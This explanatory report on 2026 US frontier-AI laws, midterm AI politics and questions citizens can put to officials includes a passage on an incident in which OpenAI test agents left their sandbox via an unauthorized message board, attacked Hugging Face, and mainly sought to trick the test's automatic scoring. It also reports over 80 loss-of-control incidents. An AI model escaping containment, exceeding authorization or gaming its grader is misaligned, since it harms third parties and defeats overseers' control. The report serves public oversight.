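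Illinois went furthest on audits. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, a duty with no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits become compulsory in January 2028. California's SB 813, by contrast, sets up a voluntary system.

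In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI explains that the compulsory Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company that promised to run three tests before each release, and ran all three, would pass even if it released a dangerous model that none of the tests was designed to catch. Wisor helped shape the bill and still calls it a huge step forward, but he wants outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release.

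### What else could explain the state laws

The July attack on Hugging Face can't explain the three main laws, because California and New York enacted theirs in 2025 and the Illinois legislature finished work on its bill on 29 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), shows that the state Senate had also voted on that bill before the committee heard it on 1 July. When Governor Newsom signed SB 813, its author, Jerry McNerney, said people had learned "just this week" that AI agents threatened humanity. The news may have helped him explain the bill, but most of his fellow senators had supported an earlier version before the news broke.

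Other incidents may have mattered more in Illinois. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the harms were "not theoretical". He mentioned a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public. The law covers the risk of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, a threshold far below human extinction. Sponsors in New York also put bioweapons and automated crime first, though their press release quoted a warning about society losing control of AI. In Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about existential risk.

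The position of AI companies is another likely explanation for which bills became law. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill with compulsory audits and more liability for developers, after technology companies opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which has neither, and which Anthropic supported. In New York, lobbyists brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53 before Governor Hochul signed it, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, then welcomed the alignment with California's law. Companies that operate nationally have reason to prefer a few similar state laws to a different one in each state.

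Industry support explains only part of what the laws contain. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill even though it required audits, which the trade group TechNet opposed because auditors had no national standards to apply. Some companies may have wanted rules that their competitors also had to follow, and others may have feared stricter ones. In the second case, public alarm could have helped the bill by making stricter rules seem likely.

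Concern about jobs, children or data centres explains the content of these laws less well, because their central duties concern catastrophic risks. It could still have made legislators more willing to regulate AI in general, but the votes can't show whether it did. Every member of the Illinois House voted yes, so there are no opponents to compare with supporters, and a yes vote doesn't reveal whether a member was worried about extinction or about chatbots and children.

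National alarm also can't explain why only some states acted, since people saw the same news everywhere. Democrats controlled the governments of California, New York and Illinois. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill with similar requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he withdrew it in 2026 and plans to try again. Party control, experienced sponsors and the local strength of the AI industry probably influenced which states passed laws.

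Measures about immediate harms have fared no better. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required employers to tell workers when they used AI to make hiring and firing decisions. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination by AI systems, but replaced it in May 2026 with one based on notices, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

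### Money and voters in the midterm elections

Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 congressional elections, and Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Half of the donations to Public First Action came from Anthropic, while Leading the Future's donors included OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The contest was partly between AI companies, so the spending is a poor measure of how worried the public was.

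The groups' success rates are also hard to interpret because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. At least 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%).

The most expensive fight took place in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. The result then cost Leading the Future a planned gift of $25 million, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled after the company's employees objected.

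Both groups largely stayed out of contested races in the general election. The Intercept, an investigative news site, calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races by late October, as HR NEWS (2026) reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Their advertising therefore probably contributed little to the Democratic victory in November, which gave the party at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate.

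Several winners had made AI an issue themselves. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who made his work on Colorado's AI laws central to his campaign. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas campaigned on unease about data centres and defeated Republican incumbents, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). It was a very good year for Democrats, though, and some of these candidates might have won without mentioning AI.

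Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and backed restrictions in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to planning rules. Most American voters had no such measure on their ballot, but the results are among the few cases in this period in which public opposition to AI companies' plans led directly to an official decision.

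In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. In the poll of May and June, only 6% of registered voters had put AI among their top two issues, but the results are not directly comparable. Voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues crucial, and the question combined AI with data centres. The economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

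People may oppose data centres for reasons other than fear of AI. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed having data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asked to explain their answers, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and other utilities, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Opponents were more likely to favour Democratic candidates even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, since people may adopt the positions of candidates they already like.

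The election made federal AI law more likely but not certain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans would have to join the Democrats.

### Whether the alarm can cross party lines

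On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington to show how broad the opposition was. The event brought nearly 300 people together with politicians, clergy, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, spoke just before Steve Bannon, a nationalist who once advised Trump in the White House.

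Sanders and Bannon both attacked AI executives but wanted different things. Sanders feared that AI would surpass human intelligence and escape control. He announced his bill to ban superintelligence and hoped that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China would negotiate a pause. Bannon wanted to curb exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. "We're not doomers," he said. It would be hard to pursue a treaty with China while cutting technological ties with it.

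The next day Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026). Sanders and Casar introduced their bill later that month. Republican leaders did not follow Bannon. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said days before the assembly that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and that companies should police their own safety.

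Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, offer an explanation of why agreement on AI is easier to find early on. They surveyed 129 state legislative offices in 44 states from December 2021 to early 2022 and studied four cases of AI regulation that had become law in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can trigger a party split:

- Politicians may define the problem in competing ways, such as corporate abuse or competition with China.
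- They may disagree over the tool, for example a ban, an audit or voluntary standards.
- A group associated with one party may become prominent, which makes the other party suspicious.
- The issue may become attached to a field where the parties already have fixed positions, such as policing.

Early supporters of AI laws could often avoid these triggers because nobody had settled what kind of issue AI was. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". A legislator worried about biased software, for instance, might avoid a fight over racial justice by presenting a bill as insurance regulation, where experts could discuss technical standards. Supporters also relied on flexible rules and on academics whom both parties found credible. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more organised and bills moved from gathering information to imposing duties.

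The survey supports only modest conclusions about legislators. It was emailed to 7,355 of them, and fewer than 2% of offices responded. Those that did were probably more interested in AI than the rest. With about 65 respondents from each party, a gap between Democrats and Republicans would need to be around 17 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they can't show whether failed bills used the same tactics. All the evidence also predates most public discussion of extinction from AI.

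The unanimous Illinois House vote in 2026 suggests that agreement was still possible in some places. The bill's sponsors defined the problem as public safety and chose reports and audits over a ban. Sanders's bill is more likely to set off two of the triggers, because it bans something and comes from a senator closely identified with the left. In November, members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the U.S. House, which more than two dozen representatives have joined. Its members plan to help write AI bills and advise Congress quickly when systems malfunction.

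### The nuclear freeze

The campaign to freeze nuclear weapons in the early 1980s is a useful comparison because it combined intense public fear with one simple demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and voters approved freeze measures that November in eight of the nine states where they were on the ballot.

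The nuclear freeze campaign got official attention but did not achieve a freeze. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. On 20 November, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Surveys before and after the broadcast generally found that it made people think more about nuclear war but did little to change their views on arms policy. New American missiles were arriving in Europe that month, and President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states a year later.

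Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles. The peace movement may have made him more willing to negotiate, but the change of leadership in Moscow may have too, and historians disagree about how much each contributed.

Like the nuclear freeze, a ban on superintelligence is a simple demand that needs the cooperation of a rival power. American states have no authority over nuclear weapons, so their voters could only send Washington a message about the freeze, but states can regulate AI companies. Campaigners who fail in Congress can still win audits and incident reporting in Illinois or California, though a state can't negotiate a treaty with China.

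### Two readings of the record

People who think alarm opened the way for law can point to the text of the state laws, which ask developers for plans to prevent mass casualties. People upset about noise from a data centre would not ask for such plans. The laws' sponsors were worried about catastrophe and could cite experts' warnings in support. The laws are also modest enough that almost everyone could support them, which fits the finding that stated support for safety standards is broad even though few people rank AI highly as a political issue.

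The opposite reading, that alarm led to statements while concrete concerns led to rules, fits Congress and the local ballots better. Warnings about extinction led to hearings, a voluntary accord and bills that haven't passed. Anger about water, noise and electricity led to dozens of local restrictions and a 73-vote majority in the Senate. Even the Illinois sponsor relied on events that had already happened. But this reading doesn't easily explain California's and New York's laws, or the repeal of Colorado's stronger rules against an everyday harm.

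Part of the disagreement is about whose alarm counts. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, when people in the Seismic Foundation's survey still ranked AI low, so its sponsors can't have been responding to strong voter pressure. More likely, experts' warnings persuaded a few legislators directly, as in Britain, and public concern made it safe for their colleagues to agree.

The midterms may have changed that, because members of Congress now have reason to think voters will punish them for siding with AI companies. If the new Congress passes limits on data centres' costs but leaves the FRONTIER Act in committee, that will support the second reading. If it also passes compulsory audits and emergency powers, there will be better evidence for the first reading than there is now, although the attack on Hugging Face could also explain those measures.

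## Questions citizens can put to those who decide

The new Congress will decide whether to take up bills on audits, liability and emergency powers, and state officials have to apply laws their legislatures have already passed. Voters who want to influence these decisions need questions that an official can answer. For example, a voter who favours safety audits could start by asking her representative who has the power to order one.

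### What makes a question actionable

An actionable question has three features:

- It goes to someone with the power to act.
- It concerns a decision that this person can still make.
- It has an answer that someone else can check.

A voter at a town hall can ask a representative, "Who may order this company to stop a test, and on what evidence?" To answer, she has to name an official and a law or admit that she can't, and the voter can then ask whether she would vote to create such a power. "Will AI kill us all?" is also an important question, but it is easier to avoid. The representative can't settle it, and nobody can check her prediction in time for it to be useful, so she can say that she takes the risk seriously and move on.

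A question is more useful when the person asked can act on it. A school board can't stop a company's test, but it can decide which chatbots pupils use at school. Timing matters too. After a council has approved a data centre, residents can still ask about the conditions for expanding it.

It also helps to ask for something an honest person could provide. In an August 2026 letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026), 29 members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI whether it would commit to safeguards that guaranteed nothing like the Hugging Face attack would happen again. No company could truthfully promise that, and OpenAI didn't respond to the question. It would have been harder for OpenAI to ignore a question it could answer more easily, such as "Which new safeguards are working today, and who outside the company has tested them?"

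A good question can get a politician to give a public answer, which voters can later compare with how the politician votes. It may not change the politician's mind, and ControlAI's mass emails brought in few signatures.

### How to use public records

Some of the records that can confirm an answer exist because a law requires them. Others depend on a company's goodwill.

| Record | Required or voluntary | What to look for |
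|---|---|---|
| System card | California requires a report on each model that a large developer releases; extra detail is voluntary | The danger level the company gave the model, the tests it ran and what went wrong |
| Safety framework | California requires large developers to publish one | The safeguards the company promises at each danger level |
| Incident report | California requires a confidential report of a "critical safety incident"; a public account is voluntary | The dates of the first warning, the discovery and the disclosure |
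| Audit or outside review | Voluntary until the Illinois audits become compulsory in January 2028 | Who chose and paid the reviewers, and what they couldn't see |
| Bill text and votes | Legislatures publish them | Whom the bill covers, when it starts, what the penalty is and whether it says "must" or "may" |
| Planning file for a data centre | Local rules determine what the developer has to submit | Studies of noise and traffic, and any conditions on the permit |

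A company can comply with California's law and still reveal little. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard for disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The duty to report on each model applies only to released models, so it wouldn't cover the internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

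A non-specialist can learn a lot by comparing a system card with the company's safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it classed as high-risk for cybersecurity. According to the House members' letter, OpenAI's framework prescribed safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), but the company didn't put them in place, saying that the model couldn't act independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law and that OpenAI said it had complied.

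According to the same letter, OpenAI had acknowledged that month that it lacked robust tests of long-range autonomy. Readers don't need to understand the model to ask how OpenAI knew that it wasn't capable of long-range autonomy.

Incident reports are harder to use because California exempts them from its Public Records Act, according to the legal text on Counsel Stack. Citizens can't obtain them through a records request, so for most incidents they have to rely on outside reviews, court filings, letters to lawmakers and what companies choose to publish.

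The best place to start with a bill is its definitions, because a bill with an ambitious title may cover very few companies or events. A roll-call vote, unlike a voice vote, shows how each member voted. Votes on amendments can reveal more than the final vote, since a member can help weaken a bill and then support it. British voters can also ask their MP to put a written question to a minister, and Parliament publishes the reply.

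### What existing lists ask

The House members' letter contains 23 numbered questions, many of them in several parts. Hawley, the Republican senator, sent OpenAI another 16 in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, asked in his own letter about earlier containment failures and restrictions on outside investigators, according to TechSpot. All three letters went to a company, and most of their questions called for it to explain its past conduct.

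*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) sorts its questions by purpose: to find out how worrying the event was, whether the company had prepared properly, and whether its systems are secure now. This makes it easier to see what an answer would change. If the agents escaped from a badly built test environment, for example, the incident is stronger evidence of the company's carelessness than of the agents' abilities.

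Lists of questions about data centres mostly concern decisions that officials haven't made yet. The simplest questions are in *Data Center Talking Points*, from the conservation group Izaak Walton League of America, which suggests asking where the water will come from and how the developer will treat wastewater. *13 Questions to Ask When Considering a Data Center Proposal* (Wood, 2026) includes similar questions for municipal officials and adds traffic, the power grid and emergencies. Oklahoma State University Extension asks whether a written drought plan is part of a permit or contract. That is a better question than whether a plan exists, because the council could enforce a plan that is part of a permit or contract.

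These publications differ more in their positions on data centres than in the questions they suggest. North Dakota State University's *Data Centers* is explicitly neutral about individual projects. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* tells cities to reject any application that can't account for the data centre's use of resources. The Alliance for the Great Lakes (2026) has the most practical format, pairing common claims with follow-up questions. For example, if a developer says a project uses far less water than traditional cooling, it advises residents to ask for specifics and documents.

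ControlAI's *How to Help* instead tells supporters which officials to contact and which policies to recommend, without listing questions to ask. That suits people who already want a ban on superintelligence, but someone still undecided would learn more by asking officials what they would do and why.

### Legislators and regulators

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should face product liability. Chris Painter, the president of the research group METR, wanted companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents. Blumenthal dismissed the White House accord as unenforceable (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Voters can ask their senators which of these remedies they would support. Bills that haven't passed when the congressional term ends in January 2027 will need to be reintroduced,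 so voters may then need to look for a new version.

Questions for a national legislator in the United States might include these:

| Question | Why it matters | Substantive answer | Evasive answer | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order an AI company to stop a test, and on what evidence? | A warning can't prevent harm if nobody has the power to act on it | Names an official, a law and a standard of proof, or admits that no such power exists | "We're watching this closely." | Current law and the text of the FRONTIER Act |
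| What would an AI "off switch" turn off, and who could use it? | Most voters like the idea, but it could mean several things | Specifies chips, access to a model or power to a data centre, and says who decides | "Humans must stay in control." | The text of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| If an AI agent breaks into a business's computers, should the developer pay? | Otherwise the victim may bear the cost | Says which losses count and whether the victim has to prove carelessness | "We must hold bad actors accountable." | The AI Agent Accountability Act and roll-call votes |
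| Would you let states keep stricter AI rules than a new federal law? | A weak federal law could replace stronger state ones | Yes or no, with the clause the legislator would accept | "We need one clear national standard." | The bill's section on state law and votes on amendments |

An "off switch" could work at three levels, according to the AI Policy Institute. Authorities could restrict access to specialised chips, a company could limit or withdraw a model, or someone could cut a data centre's power or network connection. Two politicians who support an off switch may therefore want very different laws.

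State officials are often better placed to answer questions about rules that already exist:

| Question | Why it matters | Substantive answer | Evasive answer | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company tell you if its AI escapes a test but hurts nobody? | A near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt | Points to the clause that covers it, or proposes one | "We have the strongest law in the country." | The law's definition of an incident |
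| How many incident reports have you received, and what did you do about them? | When reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the law is working | Gives a total, the broad types of incident and the number of follow-up inquiries | "We can't discuss confidential reports." | Budget hearings and yearly recommendations for changing the law |
| Who on your staff can judge a technical report from an AI company? | A report achieves little if nobody understands it | Gives the number of specialists and names any outside experts | "We work with a wide range of partners." | The agency's budget and contracts |

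### AI companies

Companies don't have to answer questions from the public, so it may help to go through a legislator, a journalist, a shareholder or a large customer. These four questions draw on the disputes that followed the Hugging Face attack:

| Question | Why it matters | Substantive answer | Evasive answer | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a test, and when did someone last do so? | Staff may notice a problem but lack the authority to act | Names a role, the conditions for stopping and a recent example | "Safety is everyone's responsibility." | The safety framework and incident accounts |
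| How many times in the past year did your agents go beyond what you authorised, and how many cases did you disclose? | One famous incident may be part of a pattern | Gives both numbers and defines what it counted | "We have published extensive information." | System cards, court filings and replies to lawmakers |
| What could your outside reviewers not see? | A review can miss whatever the company withholds | Lists the missing models, dates and documents | "We welcomed independent experts." | The section of the review on its limits |
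| When may employees give safety information to outsiders? | Staff may know about dangers that reviewers don't | Describes the procedure and the protection from retaliation | "We encourage open discussion." | The whistleblower policy and employment cases |

The last question became pressing in October, when news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the researchers said they had acted within their responsibilities, and that OpenAI denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns. A company with a clear written procedure could show whether its employees had followed it.

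### Schools and employers

A school board can choose which chatbots to buy and what to demand in the contract, though it can't redesign them. More than 70% of American children were using AI chatbots by 2025, according to Hawley's letter to technology companies in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Many pupils will therefore use chatbots whatever the board decides, but the board is still responsible for the ones it provides.

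| Question | Why it matters | Substantive answer | Evasive answer | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the board check before it approved this chatbot? | A product for adults may be unsuitable for children | Lists the tests, the results and the minimum age | "Many other districts use it." | Board minutes and the purchasing file |
| What does the supplier keep from pupils' conversations, and may it use them to train AI? | Children may reveal private information | States what the supplier keeps, for how long and for what purpose | "The supplier follows all privacy laws." | The contract and privacy agreement |
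| What happens if a pupil tells the chatbot that they are in danger? | The child may not have told anyone else | Says who gets an alert, how quickly, and what happens outside school hours | "The chatbot has safety features." | The child-protection policy and test results |

Parents in the United States can usually get minutes and contracts from a public school district. Workers at private companies have fewer public records and may have to rely on internal policies or a union agreement. In the EU and the UK, workers can also ask their employer for the personal data it holds on them.

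| Question | Why it matters | Substantive answer | Evasive answer | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI help decide whom you hire, promote or dismiss, and who can overrule it? | A software error could cost someone a job | Names the decisions, the software and the person who hears appeals | "A human is always involved." | Written policy and any legally required notices |
| What does monitoring software record about us, and who sees it? | Workers can't correct records they don't know about | Lists the data, who has access and when the company deletes it | "We only monitor for security." | The privacy notice and the worker's own data |
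| Which tasks do you expect AI to take over in the next year? | Workers need time to retrain or negotiate | Names the teams, the dates and the training on offer | "AI will free people for more creative work." | Annual reports, union agreements and public notices of mass layoffs |

### A council considering a data centre

Residents should first find out whether the council has a decision to make. If local rules permit "by-right" development, a project that fits the zoning code may not need separate approval from elected officials. The American Public Works Association says some officials are trying to end by-right development for data centres.

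| Question | Why it matters | Substantive answer | Evasive answer | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the council vote on this project, and when? | Residents may need to change the zoning code instead | Gives the date, the type of approval and the grounds for refusal | "We're still at an early stage." | The zoning code and council agenda |
| How much water and power will the centre use at full size, and who has priority in a drought? | The first phase may be much smaller than the finished centre | Gives yearly totals, peak use and an enforceable drought plan | "It uses the latest cooling technology." | The application, utility agreements and permits |
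| Who pays for new power lines if the centre uses less electricity than planned? | Other customers could inherit the cost | Names who pays and the minimum charge | "The project will pay its way." | The utility contract and electricity rates |
| How loud will the centre be at the nearest home at night? | An average for the whole site could hide a problem for neighbours | Gives a measured background level, a forecast and a legal limit | "Modern centres are very quiet." | The noise study |

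Many local ordinances require developers to submit studies with a zoning application, and noise studies are common, according to Helbing. Some developers apply before they have a tenant, as the AI Now Institute points out, so they may not know how much electricity or water the data centre will use. In that case, the council could set a maximum for either in the permit.

Developers may also give water use as a ratio:

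water usage effectiveness = annual water use in litres ÷ energy used by the computing equipment in kilowatt-hours

Residents should ask for the centre's total water use as well as its water use per kilowatt-hour, because a low ratio can still mean a lot of water. Equipment that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. At half a litre per kilowatt-hour, the centre would need 438 million litres.

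Councils usually can't regulate the AI models that companies run in a data centre. Someone who opposes a data centre because they fear superintelligence would do better to take that concern to a state or national legislator.

### Questions about the cost of rules

People who fear over-regulation can use the same three criteria. The AI Policy Institute summarises their case as a worry that premature rules would sacrifice benefits such as faster drug discovery and help China catch up or get ahead. They could ask a bill's sponsor these questions:

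1. **What will the bill cost each company, and who made the estimate?** Without a figure, nobody can compare the cost with the benefit. A substantive answer gives a range and includes staff time, while an evasive one is "Safety is priceless." Readers can check the legislature's fiscal analysis, though it may cover only the government's own costs.
2. **What is the smallest company the bill covers?** A million-dollar audit would take 0.2% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million a year, but 10% from one that earns $10 million. A good answer gives the threshold and explains it. "We don't expect problems for small businesses" doesn't. The threshold should be in the bill's definitions.
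3. **What does the bill require that existing law doesn't?** Duplicate rules add costs without making anyone safer. The sponsor should be able to name a specific gap instead of saying, "We need to update our laws for the age of AI." A committee's analysis of the bill often describes current law.
4. **When will you review the law, and what would make you repeal it?** A rule can outlive its purpose as the technology changes. A good answer gives a date and a measure of success, while "We'll keep it under review" gives neither. The bill may contain an expiry date or require a report.

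A reporting rule that is cheaper to comply with isn't necessarily weaker. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a short notice during an incident and give details later, or combine several incidents in a periodic report. They also warn against requiring companies to report only what their own risk assessments find, because a company could avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments. Sceptical and worried voters both have reason to ask whether a bill rewards companies for not looking for risks.

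A large company's support doesn't settle whether a rule is reasonable. OpenAI once fought California's SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its smaller competitors might find stricter duties harder to afford, so legislators should ask them too.

### From a headline to four questions

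In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

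Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and took responsibility the next day. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate review (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The review found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it.

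The review shows why readers should check a reviewer's access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, and three researchers spent six days there. But they didn't examine OpenAI's own investigation, and they looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Hawley also complained that they couldn't question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. The review is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did that week than of when OpenAI should have stopped them.

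A headline such as "Rogue AI agents attack company" mostly invites people to worry. It could also lead to these questions:

| Question | Whom to ask | Documents | What the public knew by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why didn't earlier warnings stop the tests, and who can stop them now? | OpenAI | Its technical report and its replies to lawmakers | Staff saw warning signs in May; OpenAI says it is centralising its response to incidents |
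| Should a company have to report an escape like this even if nobody gets hurt? | A California state legislator | The text of SB 53, the record of the August hearing and any bill to amend the law | California's emergency office said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold |
| Would you let a public official suspend a dangerous test, and on what evidence? | A member of Congress | The text of the FRONTIER Act, its list of sponsors and any votes | Congress hadn't created the power the bill proposes |
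| How many similar incidents have you found, and will you publish a list? | California's attorney general | The state's complaint against OpenAI and later court filings | The state alleges more than 80 incidents, of which OpenAI had disclosed 27 |

OpenAI's published account partly answers the first question. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and accessing the internet, but didn't understand the implications. Security systems also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued each time, according to a second letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026). A citizen could ask OpenAI who would receive such an alert today and whether that person could stop the test immediately.

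The second question arises because the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena. Three of the four types of incident require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A company may therefore have to establish how dangerous an incident was before it has to report the information others need to judge that danger. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

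On the third question, a lawsuit may be the closest thing to a power to stop tests. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta asked a California court on 16 November to order OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Bonta filed the case four months after the attack, so a lawsuit would be too slow to stop an attack that lasts a few days.

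The fourth question shows why it matters whom citizens ask. In August the House members asked OpenAI how often its agents had gone beyond their authorised limits in the past year. OpenAI replied a week after the deadline and referred them to material it had already published. Casar's second letter listed nine subjects that the company had not addressed, including how often this had happened.

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. According to the office's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. No court has tested that claim, and the state may not have counted the same events the House members asked about. But Bonta's investigators could legally demand information, whereas the House members had only sent a request. A Californian who wants to see the full list might get further by asking Bonta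 to publish it than by asking OpenAI again.

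## How public understanding is built

Citizens need to know enough to judge an official's answer when they ask who can stop a dangerous AI test. They can learn from talks, media, adult courses, school lessons or citizens' panels, which differ in how many people they reach and how much each person learns.

| Method | Reach | Cost | Depth | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public talks and media | A few hundred people in a hall, or millions for a broadcast | Low per person | Often an hour or less | Some changes of opinion, but few tests of knowledge |
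| Adult courses | More than a million sign-ups for one popular course | Low per person once the course exists | Hours to weeks | Higher test scores in some courses, but many people drop out |
| School teaching | Nearly every child | High in total, mostly for teachers' time | Potentially years | The first PISA test of AI literacy is due in 2029 |
| Citizens' panels | From about a dozen people to more than a thousand | High per person | Usually several days | Large changes of opinion in some cases, with uneven influence on officials |

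### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works on science education at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

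*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys of the audience before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They were told to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

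The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. If the people who didn't complete both surveys kept their original views, the mean for the whole audience rose by only about three points.

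People who had heard less about the subject moved most:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The first row describes nine people out of 15, so the true rate among similar people could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the arguments. Respondents reported their earlier exposure only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known.

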